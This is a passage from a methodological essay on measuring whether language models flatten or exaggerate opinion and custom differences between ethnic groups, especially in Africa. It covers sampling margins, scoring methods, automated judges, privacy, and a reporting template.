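Chen and colleagues report that the models gave country too much weight in nearly every comparison. This result is much less secure than the one about American politics, because of the number of simulated respondents. If answers have nothing to do with group membership, the share that groups appear to explain by chance is, on average,

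(number of groups − 1) / (number of respondents − 1)

The American data had about 99 simulated respondents per question, in seven political categories. Chance alone would produce a share of about 6%, which can't account for 60%. The World Values Survey data had about 91 simulated respondents per question, from 63 countries. With one or two respondents per country, each country's average is close to their individual answers, and chance alone would produce a share of about 69%. The human share came from more than 90,000 people, so it wasn't inflated this way. The researchers' robustness checks don't address this problem, which could also have somewhat raised even the smaller American medians.

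The wording of the single-answer prompt may also matter, because it told the model to "predict how this specific person would answer" from the profile alone. A forecaster who knows that 60% of the Akan and 40% of the Ewe support a proposal should guess "yes" for any one Akan and "no" for any one Ewe. If the forecaster does this every time, ethnic group explains 100% of the variation in the predictions, compared with 4% in the actual answers. The forecaster's beliefs about both groups are correct, so the exaggeration comes entirely from asking for a best guess.

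This can't be the whole explanation, since the index was also positive when the models stated percentages. But to measure a model's stereotypes, a designer should ask for percentages or sample answers from the model's probabilities, rather than collect best guesses.

### How both errors can occur together

An invented example shows how the two sets of findings fit together. Two equally large groups answer a question on a scale from 1 to 10. In the first group, half the people answer 4 and half answer 8, so the average is 6. In the second, half answer 2 and half answer 6, so the average is 4. Everyone is two points from their group's average, so the variance within the groups is 4. Each group's average is one point from the overall average of 5, so the variance between the groups is 1. Group membership therefore explains 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%, of the total variance.

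| | First group | Second group | Gap between averages | Spread inside each group | Share explained | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | Half 4, half 8 | Half 2, half 6 | 2 | 2 | 20% | |
| Model A | Half 7, half 9 | Half 1, half 3 | 6 | 1 | 90% | +0.70 |
| Model B | Half 5, half 6 | Half 4, half 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% | +0.30 |
| Model C | Half 4, half 6 | Half 4, half 6 | 0 | 1 | 0% | −0.20 |

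All three models give answers that vary too little within each group. Model A also exaggerates the difference between the groups, while Model C erases it by giving both groups the same answers.

Model B both flattens the groups and stereotypes them. It halves the real gap between their averages, but its index is still positive because it shrinks the variety within the groups even more. A test that reports only the averages or only the index would miss one of these errors.

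#### Evidence from American parties

In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) measured the gap, the spread and the share on the same answers. They wrote a persona for each real respondent in their test samples from three American surveys. The real and simulated samples were the same size, so small sample sizes inflate the results for both alike. The table gives each result as a multiple of the human value, so 1 is a perfect match.

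| Model | Gap between Democrats and Republicans | Spread inside each party | Share explained by party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1.4 to 1.8 | 0.83 to 0.91 | 2.5 to 3.2 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 1.6 to 1.8 | 0.56 to 0.63 | 3.2 to 4.3 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol (one survey) | 2.2 | 0.41 | 7.6 |

All three models behave like Model A. GPT-6.1-Sol, which the researchers ran in October 2026, was the most extreme. It answered all the questions for a persona at once, which may have made its answers more ideologically consistent, so the comparison with the other two isn't quite fair.

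Simulated people were also more consistent across subjects than real people, most of whom don't take every opinion from their party. Opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and health care for veterans, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as among real respondents.

These findings may not carry over to ethnic groups. Americans choose a party partly because of their opinions, but few people choose their ethnic group that way. The internet also has a lot of text about what Democrats and Republicans think, while a model's training data may include very little about the opinions of the Dagomba. A model could therefore exaggerate the difference between Democrats and Republicans and still attribute identical answers to the Dagomba and the Akan.

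#### Evidence from countries, including Ghana

Work on countries points towards Model B. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues, 2026) placed a Gemma model's answers on the World Values Survey's cultural map. When the model was asked to answer as a typical human, its answers fell among the Catholic countries of Europe. When the prompt named a country, the answers moved towards that country's real position but consistently stopped short of it. They also varied far less than the answers of the country's people.

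The main comparison covered ten countries, and Ghana was the only African one. The researchers picked nine of them, including Ghana, from the outer edge of the map, where models have the most room to fall short. Models might do better on a country nearer the middle. Ghana's answers also predate the survey's seventh wave, so some of the gap could reflect changes in Ghanaian opinion since then.

If models also behave this way with peoples within a country, an "Ewe" prompt would shift the answers only slightly from the general "Ghanaian" ones, and nearly every Ewe persona would give the same answer. Differences between group averages would look too small, and the answers would still leave out the views of Ewe people who disagree with the majority.

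### Whether better prompts restore the variety

Bang and colleagues made simulated opinions less rigid by raising the temperature, which makes a model's answers more random, by telling the model that real people often hold mixed views, and by giving each persona a life story. These changes worked mainly by adding noise. When the researchers put the same questions to a persona twice, its answers agreed much less often than a real person's do. On Qwen, the consistency of repeated answers was 33 to 59% of the human level over ten days. At a high temperature, a simulated Ewe trader may oppose a tax one week and no longer oppose it the next, which a real trader usually wouldn't do.

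Bang and colleagues got better results by giving each persona lasting traits: a level of interest in politics, personal priorities such as tradition or security, and some subjects on which it disagrees with its party. They also adjusted each party's answers to match the percentages among real party members in one half of each survey, then tested on the other half. The simulated public became more varied and stayed consistent, though it still didn't fully match real people.

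Abels and colleagues instead started from real survey respondents. They turned each person's answers to the questions behind the cultural map, on topics such as religion and authority, into a short description. The model then answered other survey questions as that person. This reduced errors for most combinations of model and country, with the largest improvements in countries that models usually represent badly, such as Ghana. Once the prompt included this description, adding the person's nationality made only a modest difference.

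An African test could borrow either approach, but it would mainly measure whether the model can infer one opinion from another. A prompt that says a person is religious, trusts the authorities and opposes divorce already gives the model much of what a survey would find out. Good results would therefore reveal little about what the model associates with the word "Ewe", which is all it has to go on when a user mentions their ethnic group in passing. To detect flattening or exaggeration, a designer should test the plain label first and keep the richer prompt as a comparison.

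### What tests with African respondents have found

SimBench contains the largest collection of African survey answers in a published test. Hu and colleagues combined 20 datasets, including Afrobarometer's ninth round, which has 213 questions asked in 39 countries. The Afrobarometer data include each respondent's ethnic group, country and religion. In 1,531 of the test cases, a model has to predict how a subgroup of these respondents answered.

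Hu and colleagues don't publish scores by African country or ethnic group. They report results for ten kinds of characteristic, including religion, education and gender, but these results combine Afrobarometer data with surveys from other parts of the world. For individual countries, they give only the number of test cases, such as 34 subgroup cases for Kenya and 20 for Ghana. The published results therefore don't show whether models confuse the Akan with the Ewe.

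Five of the strongest models in Hu and colleagues' study did one to five points worse at predicting subgroups than at predicting the whole population on the same questions. The drop was largest, at about ten points, for groups defined by how religious they were. Hu and colleagues chose questions on which subgroups differ a lot, so the drop would probably be smaller on ordinary questions.

Even a score for each ethnic group would leave the direction of the errors unclear. SimBench scores a prediction as

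100 × (1 − D / E)

where D is the percentage of the model's answers that would have to change to match the real ones, and E is the same figure for a guess that divides the answers equally among the options. (In practice, E is an average over each dataset.) A perfect prediction scores 100, and the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, averaged 40.8. Now suppose that 60% of the Akan and 40% of the Ewe support a proposal. A model that gives 50% for both misses each group by ten points. So does a model that gives 70% for the Akan and 30% for the Ewe. The two get identical scores, although one has erased the gap and the other has doubled it.

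SimBench also leaves out small ethnic groups, because it includes only subgroups with at least 300 respondents. That is a quarter of the sample in a country where Afrobarometer interviewed 1,200 people. It also groups people by only one characteristic at a time, so it can compare the Ewe with the Akan or women with men, but not Ewe women with Akan women.

#### Four peoples standing for a subcontinent

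*LLMs, Virtual Users, and Bias* (Sinacola, Pachot and Petit, 2025) used ethnic groups but then merged them. It drew respondents from the World Values Survey to represent nine regions. Its "Sub-Saharan Africa" sample had 384 people, with 96 from each of four groups: Hausa from Nigeria, Oromo from Ethiopia, Kikuyu from Kenya and Ndebele from Zimbabwe. The models had to predict each person's answers to 30 yes-or-no questions.

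On average, the models were right 59.3% of the time for the African group, 67.6% for Europe and 55.9% for North Africa. The models, which included Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, were small even for their time. The result supports only the claim that these models predicted these 384 Africans less accurately than they predicted a similar number of Europeans.

The sample can't support a claim about sub-Saharan Africa. The Hausa are the only West Africans in it, and it includes no one from central Africa. It has no Yoruba, Amhara, Luo or Shona, so it doesn't represent Nigeria, Ethiopia, Kenya or Zimbabwe either. The Ndebele, a minority in Zimbabwe, count as much as the far more numerous Hausa. Sinacola and colleagues chose 384 people because that number gives a margin of error of five points, but that margin applies to a random sample of the whole population, not to equal numbers from four selected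 peoples.

The study also gives no separate score for each people. An average of 59.3% could mean that the models did about equally well on all four, or that they were right, say, 70% of the time for the Kikuyu and 48% for the Ndebele. The researchers sampled each ethnic group separately, so they could have reported a score for each, but the test's label hides any difference between the groups, however the models performed.

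The comparison with Europe also has a weakness, because people in some regions agree more, which makes their answers easier to predict. If 80% of Europeans gave the same answer to each question and only 60% of Africans did, a model that always picked the majority answer would score 80% for Europe and 60% for Africa without any bias against Africans. Calculating a baseline like Chen and colleagues' lookup table for each region would show how much of the eight-point gap comes from this difference in agreement.

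*Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) describes another African precedent, an earlier study that used model personas to repeat a sociological survey from Egypt and the United States in Arabic and English. It also notes that few studies isolate how persona prompts affect subgroup differences within a single survey. No published study yet appears to have compared models' answers with real Afrobarometer responses for each ethnic group separately.

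### A European example of analysis below the country level

Researchers at Ghent University have carried out the kind of analysis that Afrobarometer data would allow. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, used the European Social Survey, with 50,116 respondents in 29 European countries and Israel. They put its questions on values and opinions to ten models, without personas, and compared each model's usual answer with every respondent's. On a single question the score is

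1 − (distance between the two answers) / (number of options)

and a person's overall score is the average across questions. The researchers then asked which kinds of people had high scores.

Swedes were closest to the models and Bulgarians furthest away, with a difference of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. Among social characteristics, religion made the largest difference, with Protestants scoring 0.05 higher than Muslims and Eastern Orthodox Christians. People with more education and higher incomes also scored higher. These gaps are small, but they went in much the same direction for most models.

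Country alone explained 7 to 28% of the variation in people's scores, depending on the model. That was at least as much as 15 social characteristics explained combined. Country and the social characteristics together explained more than either did alone, 28 to 43%, so neither could replace the other.

Wightman and colleagues also checked whether countries differed only because they had different mixes of people. They reweighted the respondents so that every country had roughly the same mix of education, religion, income and so on, but the gaps between countries barely shrank. A Bulgarian and a Swede with similar backgrounds still tended to differ in how closely the models matched them.

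When the researchers used only 21 questions about abstract values, such as how much a person cares about tradition or success, country mattered much less for most models. The choice of questions may also explain part of the disagreement among the African cluster studies.

The Ghent study can't show whether models erase or exaggerate group differences, because each model gave one set of answers for everybody. It shows whose opinions a model's default answers resemble. Two of the models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large, often chose the middle of the scale, which is never very far from anyone's answer. Some of their high scores may reflect cautious answering more than similar values.

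#### What an Afrobarometer version would need

Wightman and colleagues call for the same analysis with Afrobarometer. Their only measure of ethnicity was whether people felt part of their country's ethnic majority, which would be useless in a country with no ethnic majority. An African version should use the ethnic groups people say they belong to, along with home language, religion, region and education.

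The reweighting step would also need to change, because it works only if each kind of person exists in every country. Researchers can give Ghana and Kenya the same mix of education because both have secondary-school graduates, but they can't give them the same ethnic mix, because there are hardly any Kikuyu in Ghana. They therefore have to study ethnic differences within each country first. Peoples who live on both sides of a border, such as the Ewe of Ghana and Togo, are the exception, and could help to separate the influence of country from that of ethnicity.

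To study flattening and exaggeration, the researcher would add personas. For Ghana, one prompt could ask what percentage of Ghanaians would choose each option, and others could ask the same about Akan, Ewe and Dagomba Ghanaians. Here is an invented result for a question about women's leadership:

| | Akan | Ewe | Dagomba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real support | 66% | 62% | 48% |
| Model, told only "Ghanaian" | 61% | 61% | 61% |
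| Model, told the people | 70% | 69% | 20% |

The country prompt hides the Dagomba's lower support. Naming the people gets the order right but widens the gap between the Akan and the Dagomba from 18 points to 50. It also shrinks the gap between the Akan and the Ewe from four points to one, though a difference that small could easily be chance. Saying that this model "flattens" or "exaggerates" differences overall would be wrong for one of the pairs, so the researcher should look at each pair separately.

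Another set of prompts could mention the ethnic group alongside other details, such as age, schooling, religion and town. If the Dagomba figure rises from 20% to 45%, the model was probably relying on the label because it had nothing else to use. The researcher could also replace the label with a typical name. Wang and colleagues found that models' answers were often closer to those of real Black men and women in the United States when prompts used names instead of labels. In Ghana a name may also signal religion, so the comparison would need both Muslim and Christian names from the same ethnic group, where both exist.

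## Scoring, sample size and reporting

Suppose a country has three peoples, with 60%, 30% and 10% of the population, and each has a different rule about who inherits a house. A model that always gives the largest people's rule can score 100%, 60% or 33%, depending on how the designer counts:

| Scoring method | Score | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| One national answer key with the largest people's rule | 100% | How often the model agrees with the majority |
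| A key for each people, weighted by population | 60% | The chance that a randomly chosen person gets the right rule for their own people |
| A key for each people, all counted equally | 33% | The share of peoples whose rule the model gets right |

The 100% score is useful only to someone from the largest people. A ministry that wants one chatbot for the whole country should look first at the 60%, because it reflects how many users would get a correct answer. An organisation that represents small peoples would learn more from the 33%, which counts each people equally. Equal counting can also mislead, because a model that answered correctly for the two smaller peoples but not for the largest would score 67% while giving most of the country a wrong answer.

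*Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages* (2021) treats the two methods as ends of one scale. In this example, each people's weight would be proportional to

population^τ

Setting τ to 1 weights peoples by population, and setting it to 0 weights them equally. At 0.5, the model in the example would score 47%, which has no obvious meaning for a user. Publishing the scores at both 0 and 1 is clearer, as *GlobalBench* (2023) does for language software. *SD-QA* (2021), which tests spoken questions in different dialects, suggests a simple measure of unfairness, the best score minus the worst. In the example, that gap is 100 points. A model that answered 60% of questions correctly for every people would have the same population-weighted score as the example model, but a gap of zero.

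### Comparing the size of differences

Opinions have no answer key, so the designer has to compare the model's differences between groups with the real ones. A simple ratio illustrates the idea:

spread between groups in the model's answers / spread between groups among people

"Spread" here means the highest group's percentage minus the lowest group's. Dividing the model's spread by the real spread gives a ratio. Zero means the model flattens the differences between groups, one means its spread is the right size, and anything above one means it exaggerates them. The figures below are invented.

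| Support for a proposal | First people | Second people | Third people | Spread | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 70% | 50% | 40% | 30 | |
| Model A | 55% | 55% | 55% | 0 | 0 |
| Model B | 68% | 52% | 38% | 30 | 1 |
| Model C | 90% | 50% | 30% | 60 | 2 |
| Model D | 40% | 50% | 70% | 30 | 1 |
| Model E | 95% | 75% | 65% | 30 | 1 |

Models B, D and E all have a ratio of one, but only B is accurate. Model D swaps the first and third peoples, and Model E overestimates support by 25 points everywhere. The ratio also does not measure disagreement within each people, so the between-group share should be reported with it.

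Dividing the model's gap by the real gap for each pair of peoples, and keeping the signs, shows where the model has reversed a difference. For the first and third peoples, Model D's gap is −30 points and the real gap is +30, so the ratio is −1. In *Necessary for What?*, Wang, Shan and Ku (2026) used signed ratios like this on two American surveys. They gave eleven open models each respondent's profile and eight of that person's earlier answers, then had the models predict the rest. Where groups really differed by at least five points, the median model predicted a difference about a fifth as large. For ethnic origin, the predicted difference was close to zero.

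The models also got the direction wrong for about one in nine of the clear differences they produced, and for almost half of those involving ethnic origin. In one survey, Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government is not responsible for providing an adequate income in retirement, but in seven of the eleven models, atheists were more likely to say so.

Chen and colleagues, whose stereotyping index suggested exaggeration, also compared the gaps between groups directly. Claude Sonnet 4.6's median gap was 2.3 times the real one on American questions and 2.5 times on World Values Survey questions. It picked the wrong group as the most extreme in 50% and 72% of comparisons, respectively.

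Differences in method may explain much of the conflict between these results. Wang, Shan and Ku averaged the models' probabilities over at least 1,000 respondents. Chen and colleagues' figures for Sonnet come from single best guesses by about 100 simulated respondents per question, which can inflate the gaps for the same reasons it can inflate the stereotyping index. If 100 respondents were split into seven equal groups and answered yes or no at random, chance would produce a gap of about 36 points.

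Chen and colleagues also included groups that barely differ, which can make the ratio of the model's gap to the real gap very large. On one question about government responsibility, people with different levels of education differed by less than five points, but the model's groups differed by 74, a ratio of 16. A designer should publish both gaps beside any ratio, and omit the ratio when the survey can't distinguish the real gap from zero.

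### What a small survey group can show

For a percentage p from n randomly chosen people, the usual margin of error at 95% confidence is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

If researchers repeated the survey many times, the range within this margin would include the true figure about 95% of the time. The margin is widest when opinion splits evenly, as in this table:

| People interviewed in each group | Margin for one group | Margin for the gap between two groups |
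|---|---|---|
| 50 | 14 points | 20 points |
| 100 | 10 points | 14 points |
| 300 | 6 points | 8 points |
| 1,200 | 3 points | 4 points |

Afrobarometer's *Africans want elections but don't trust electoral management bodies* (2026) gives a margin of error of three percentage points for national samples of 1,200 adults and two points for samples of 2,400. But within a country, an ethnic group that makes up 8% of the population would have only about 96 respondents in a sample of 1,200, which gives a margin of ten points.

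Samples of 50 or 100 people per group are too small to detect many real differences. If two peoples differ by ten points and researchers interview 100 from each, the difference will be statistically significant only about three times in ten. With 50 from each, it will be significant about one time in six. The gaps calculated earlier from the between-group shares for six African countries ranged from 7 to 17 points.

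Even these figures are optimistic, because survey teams usually interview several people in each place they visit, and neighbours tend to give similar answers. Interviewing m people per place multiplies the variance by about 1 + (m − 1)r, where r is the correlation between neighbours' answers. With eight interviews per place and a correlation of 0.1, 100 respondents give about as much precision as 59 chosen independently, and the margin of error grows from 10 points to 13.

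The most direct remedy is to survey more people. Detecting a ten-point gap four times out of five takes about 390 people in each group. A national survey could interview extra members of a small ethnic group and then reduce their weight in the national figure. This is expensive, because halving the margin of error takes four times as many interviews.

Pooling existing results is cheaper than interviewing more people. If the wording hasn't changed and opinions have stayed much the same, a designer can combine several rounds of a survey. Four rounds with 50 respondents each give a sample of 200 and a margin of error of seven percentage points. The designer can also combine a group's result with the national one. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) estimates how much the overall result reveals about a group in American polls. In one survey, the overall result was as informative about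 a political party's supporters as interviewing 11 of them. In another, it was as informative about a demographic or political group as interviewing 36 of its members.

Suppose 40% of 50 respondents from one people support a proposal, compared with 60% nationally. If the national figure is given the weight of 36 respondents, the pooled estimate is (50 × 40 + 36 × 60) / 86, or 48%. This may well be a better estimate of the people's opinion, but it shrinks the apparent gap from 20 points to 12. A test for flattening that used the pooled estimate would therefore compare the model with human data that had already been partly flattened, so a designer should publish the unpooled figure too. The value of 36 comes from American groups, and African peoples may differ from their national averages by more or less than those groups do.

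When the margin of error is wide, researchers can say only that they could not tell whether two peoples differ. Claiming that the two agree requires separate evidence. Wang, Shan and Ku treated a model's difference as negligible only if its whole 90% range lay within five points of zero. By that standard, a survey would need more than 540 people from each group, even if the two percentages were identical. Few African peoples have that many respondents in a single survey round.

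### What 65 questions can show

A test's questions are a sample of those the designer could have asked, so its scores have a margin of error. With 65 questions, the margin is 12 points for a score near 50%. The usual formula for the margin works badly for high scores. GPT-5 answered 64 of 65 questions correctly in English in the test by Gali and colleagues, and the formula gives a range of 95.5% to 101.5% for that score.

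*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) found that these ranges, besides including impossible scores, miss the true score too often. In simulations with 100 questions, ranges that should have included the true score 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time, and less often on smaller tests. The paper recommends Bayesian methods or the Wilson interval, a formula that allows for small samples. For GPT-5, the Wilson interval runs from 92% to 99.7% in English and from 79% to 95% in Yoruba.

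Those ranges overlap, but GPT-5 answered the same questions in both languages, so comparing its answers question by question is more informative. It made one mistake in English and seven in Yoruba. If it missed the same question in Yoruba that it missed in English, six answers got worse and none got better. A split that uneven would occur by chance about 3% of the time. If the English mistake was on a different question, seven answers got worse and one got better, which would occur by chance about 7% of the time. Only in the first case is the drop significant at the usual 5% level, and readers would need each answer to be published, rather than just the totals, to tell which case applies.

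Scores by topic are much less precise. Gali and colleagues name at least eight topics, such as oaths and pregnancy, which leaves about eight questions for each and a margin of error of up to 35 percentage points. Answers to questions about the same custom also tend to be right or wrong together. Someone who knows Awkunanaw's kola nut ceremony will probably get several questions about it right, so ten such questions are weaker evidence than ten about different customs. Margins calculated as if the questions were independent will be too narrow.

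### How far to trust an automated judge

Open-ended answers take people a long time to mark, so many researchers use a language model as the judge. Uzor and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash mark 1,238 of the answers about Igbo culture that their linguist had marked. They measured agreement between the two with weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

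| What they marked | Weighted kappa | Linguist's average, out of 2 | Gemini's average, out of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language quality | 0.833 | 1.49 | 1.58 |
| Cultural accuracy | 0.112 | 0.05 | 0.57 |
| Cultural richness | 0.100 | 0.05 | 0.51 |

Gemini could judge whether an answer was well written, but its marks for cultural accuracy did little to predict the linguist's. The two gave the same accuracy mark 60% of the time, but the linguist nearly always gave zero, so a judge that gave every answer zero would have matched at least 94% of the linguist's marks. The two low kappas, for accuracy and richness, are not fully independent, because the linguist gave each answer the same mark for both.

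With only one human rater, the study can't show how much of the disagreement was due to Gemini. In *Toward Cultural Alignment*, Ochieng, Ali and colleagues (2026) had nineteen people from five African communities score 199 AI-generated illustrated stories from 0 to 100 for how well they fitted the community's life. Several people scored each community's material. They also tried five newer AI judges, including GPT-5.5.

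| Community | Agreement among the people | Correlation between judges and people | Squared correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo, Kenya | 0.60 to 0.63 | 0.82 to 0.89 | 0.67 to 0.79 |
| Hausa, Nigeria | 0.81 | 0.67 to 0.80 | 0.45 to 0.64 |
| Kikuyu, Kenya | 0.60 to 0.63 | 0.50 to 0.64 | 0.25 to 0.41 |
| Xichangana, Mozambique | 0.33 | 0.39 to 0.51 | 0.15 to 0.26 |
| AmaXhosa, South Africa | 0.60 to 0.63 | 0.26 to 0.40 | 0.07 to 0.16 |

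Disagreement among raters may explain the weak results for Xichangana, because a judge can't track people's opinions closely if the people disagree. But the amaXhosa raters agreed with each other about as well as the Luo raters did, and none of the judges tracked their scores reliably, so disagreement can't explain the amaXhosa results. A single score for how well a judge works "in Africa" would hide this failure.

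The judges also erred in both directions. They scored the Xichangana stories 35 to 45 points higher than people did, while two of them scored the Kikuyu stories 14 to 16 points too low. *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), which tested language lessons in ten African languages, found that people generally gave higher marks than GPT-5.2. A designer can't assume that every judge is too lenient.

Model judges seem to do better when they can compare an answer with a definite solution. On riddles from different communities, *CulturalRiddles* (2026) found kappas of 0.79 to 0.81 between judges and people, close to the agreement between two people. Judges may also find it easier to choose between two answers than to mark one. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports average agreement in Indian languages of 0.49 for comparisons and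 0.31 for single marks.

Even a good model judge may be weakest on the subgroup differences that matter here. In *CURE* (2025), a judge's scores correlated with people's at 0.72 to 0.81, but 38% of the 78 largest disagreements concerned differences between subgroups. Giving the judge the community's own rule and asking whether an answer matches it is safer than asking whether the answer seems authentically Igbo.

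#### Correcting the judge's scores

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns against running statistical tests on a judge's raw scores, even when agreement with people is high. A judge with a small but steady preference for one model can create a difference that doesn't exist. Arawjo recommends using a sample of human marks to estimate the judge's bias. In its simplest form, the corrected score is

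judge's average on all answers + (people's average − judge's average, on the answers both marked)

The correction needs at least 15 human marks. Arawjo considers a judge worth using if its squared correlation with human marks is at least 0.4, and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. By that rule, all five judges are good enough for the Luo and Hausa stories, but none is good enough for the amaXhosa stories.

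A judge's scores need a separate correction for each community. Suppose a judge gives Xichangana stories 62 on average and Kikuyu stories 50. On the stories that people also scored, the judge's scores were 39 points too high for Xichangana and 15 too low for Kikuyu. The corrected scores are 23 and 65, which reverses the order. Subtracting the average bias of 12 points from both would give 50 and 38, which leaves the order wrong.

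### The costs of recording ethnicity

Sorting respondents into finer groups requires more personal information, which can make them easier to identify. In one of Wang, Shan and Ku's surveys, four demographic details singled out only 0.1% of respondents, eight survey answers singled out 18%, and the details and answers together singled out 90%. Removing names is therefore weak protection, particularly for members of a small people, whom a neighbour might recognise from just "Jonam, widow, sixties, fishing family".

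European data protection law gives ethnic origin and religion special protection. Wang, Shan and Ku's models also did worst on these characteristics, so respondents would have disclosed some of their most sensitive details for some of the least accurate results. For national totals, the open models did about as well with profiles from census data or invented people as with the respondents' own, but comparisons between groups needed the real profiles. A designer can keep ethnicity in a private file for analysis and send it to a model only when the test is about ethnic differences.

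Some surveys have no ethnic data to protect. A code list for an African survey, published by the data service DataFirst, has one code for "Not asked in the country" and another for people who give only a national identity. An analyst should keep these codes separate, because only the second represents an answer. Afrobarometer does ask about ethnicity in Botswana. IHSN's *Q81. Ethnic community, cultural group or tribe* (2021) records the question interviewers asked 1,200 people there: "What is your ethnic community, cultural group or tribe?"

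Rwanda has strong reasons for not asking people their ethnicity. During the 1994 genocide, killers at roadblocks picked out Tutsi using the ethnic identity cards introduced under Belgian rule. The government later removed ethnicity from the cards, and the census doesn't record it. Rwanda also isn't among the 38 countries in Afrobarometer's 2024/2025 round. Home language can stand in for ethnicity in Zambia, but not in Rwanda, where Hutu and Tutsi speak the same language. A test there should report results for the country or its regions and state that it can't compare ethnic groups.

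Ethnic results can do political harm elsewhere too. A table of which peoples support the president could help a party decide which districts to neglect or intimidate, even if the figures were wrong. With six of Wang, Shan and Ku's eleven models, a researcher would have concluded that Americans of Mexican origin were less likely than those of English origin to think American ancestry important for being truly American, although the respondents had said the opposite. A similar error about two peoples in conflict could spread long before anyone checked it against a survey.

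Without ethnic data, nobody can find out that a model applies the Akan rule to Ewe families. The sensible compromise is to collect the ethnic data the test needs but publish less of it. For customs, a locality is often enough. For opinions, a designer can publish how far the model's answers were from each group's, but not the group's answers. Members of the groups concerned should see the results before publication and be able to object.

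### A reporting template

A report on a test should also state what the designers dropped. In *MAKIEVAL*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) disclose that they tried prompts in Hausa and Yoruba but dropped them because open models produced poor text. Without that note, a reader who saw Nigeria among the countries might assume that the test covered Nigerian languages.

The template below is filled in for an invented test, including the figures for Ohafia. Ranges are at 95% confidence.

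| Item | Report |
|---|---|
| Name | Inheritance rules in Ohafia and one patrilineal Igbo town |
| Purpose | Choosing a model for a legal-advice line that serves both places |
| Source of the answers | 24 adults in each place, interviewed separately in Igbo, March to May 2026 |
| Rule for the answer key | At least 20 of the 24 agree; seven disputed questions are in a separate file with all the answers |
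| Questions | 20 pairs with different right answers, such as who inherits farmland; 10 control pairs with the same answer, such as who inherits a house site |
| Method | Four options in random order, a new conversation for each question, only the place named; exact model version and date in the data file |
| Unusable answers | None |
| Score by place | Ohafia: 9 of 20 (45%, range 26% to 66%). Town: 18 of 20 (90%, range 70% to 97%) |
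| Combined score | 68% with the places counted equally; 56% weighted by their populations of 125,000 and 40,000 |
| Pairs with both answers right | 8 of 20 (40%, range 22% to 61%); guessing would give about one |
| Control questions | 19 of 20 |
| Type of mistake | 9 of the 11 wrong answers about Ohafia were the town's rule |
| Opinions | 200 adults in each place on whether daughters should inherit farmland: 62% yes in Ohafia and 41% in the town, a gap of 21 points, plus or minus 10. Model: 55% and 52%. Ratio: 0.14, in the right direction |
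| Open-ended answers | Two residents of each place marked them: 5 of 20 right for Ohafia, 15 of 20 for the town. No automated judge, because its squared correlation with the Ohafia raters was 0.12 |
| Left out | Anyone under 18, other Igbo communities, and inheritance under state law |
| Privacy | Ages in 20-year bands, no village names, no individual records sent to the model's provider |
| Claim the results support | The model knows the town's rules much better than Ohafia's, and usually gives the town's rule when it is wrong about Ohafia |
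| Claims they don't support | "The model knows Igbo culture"; "the model is safe for legal advice in Nigeria" |
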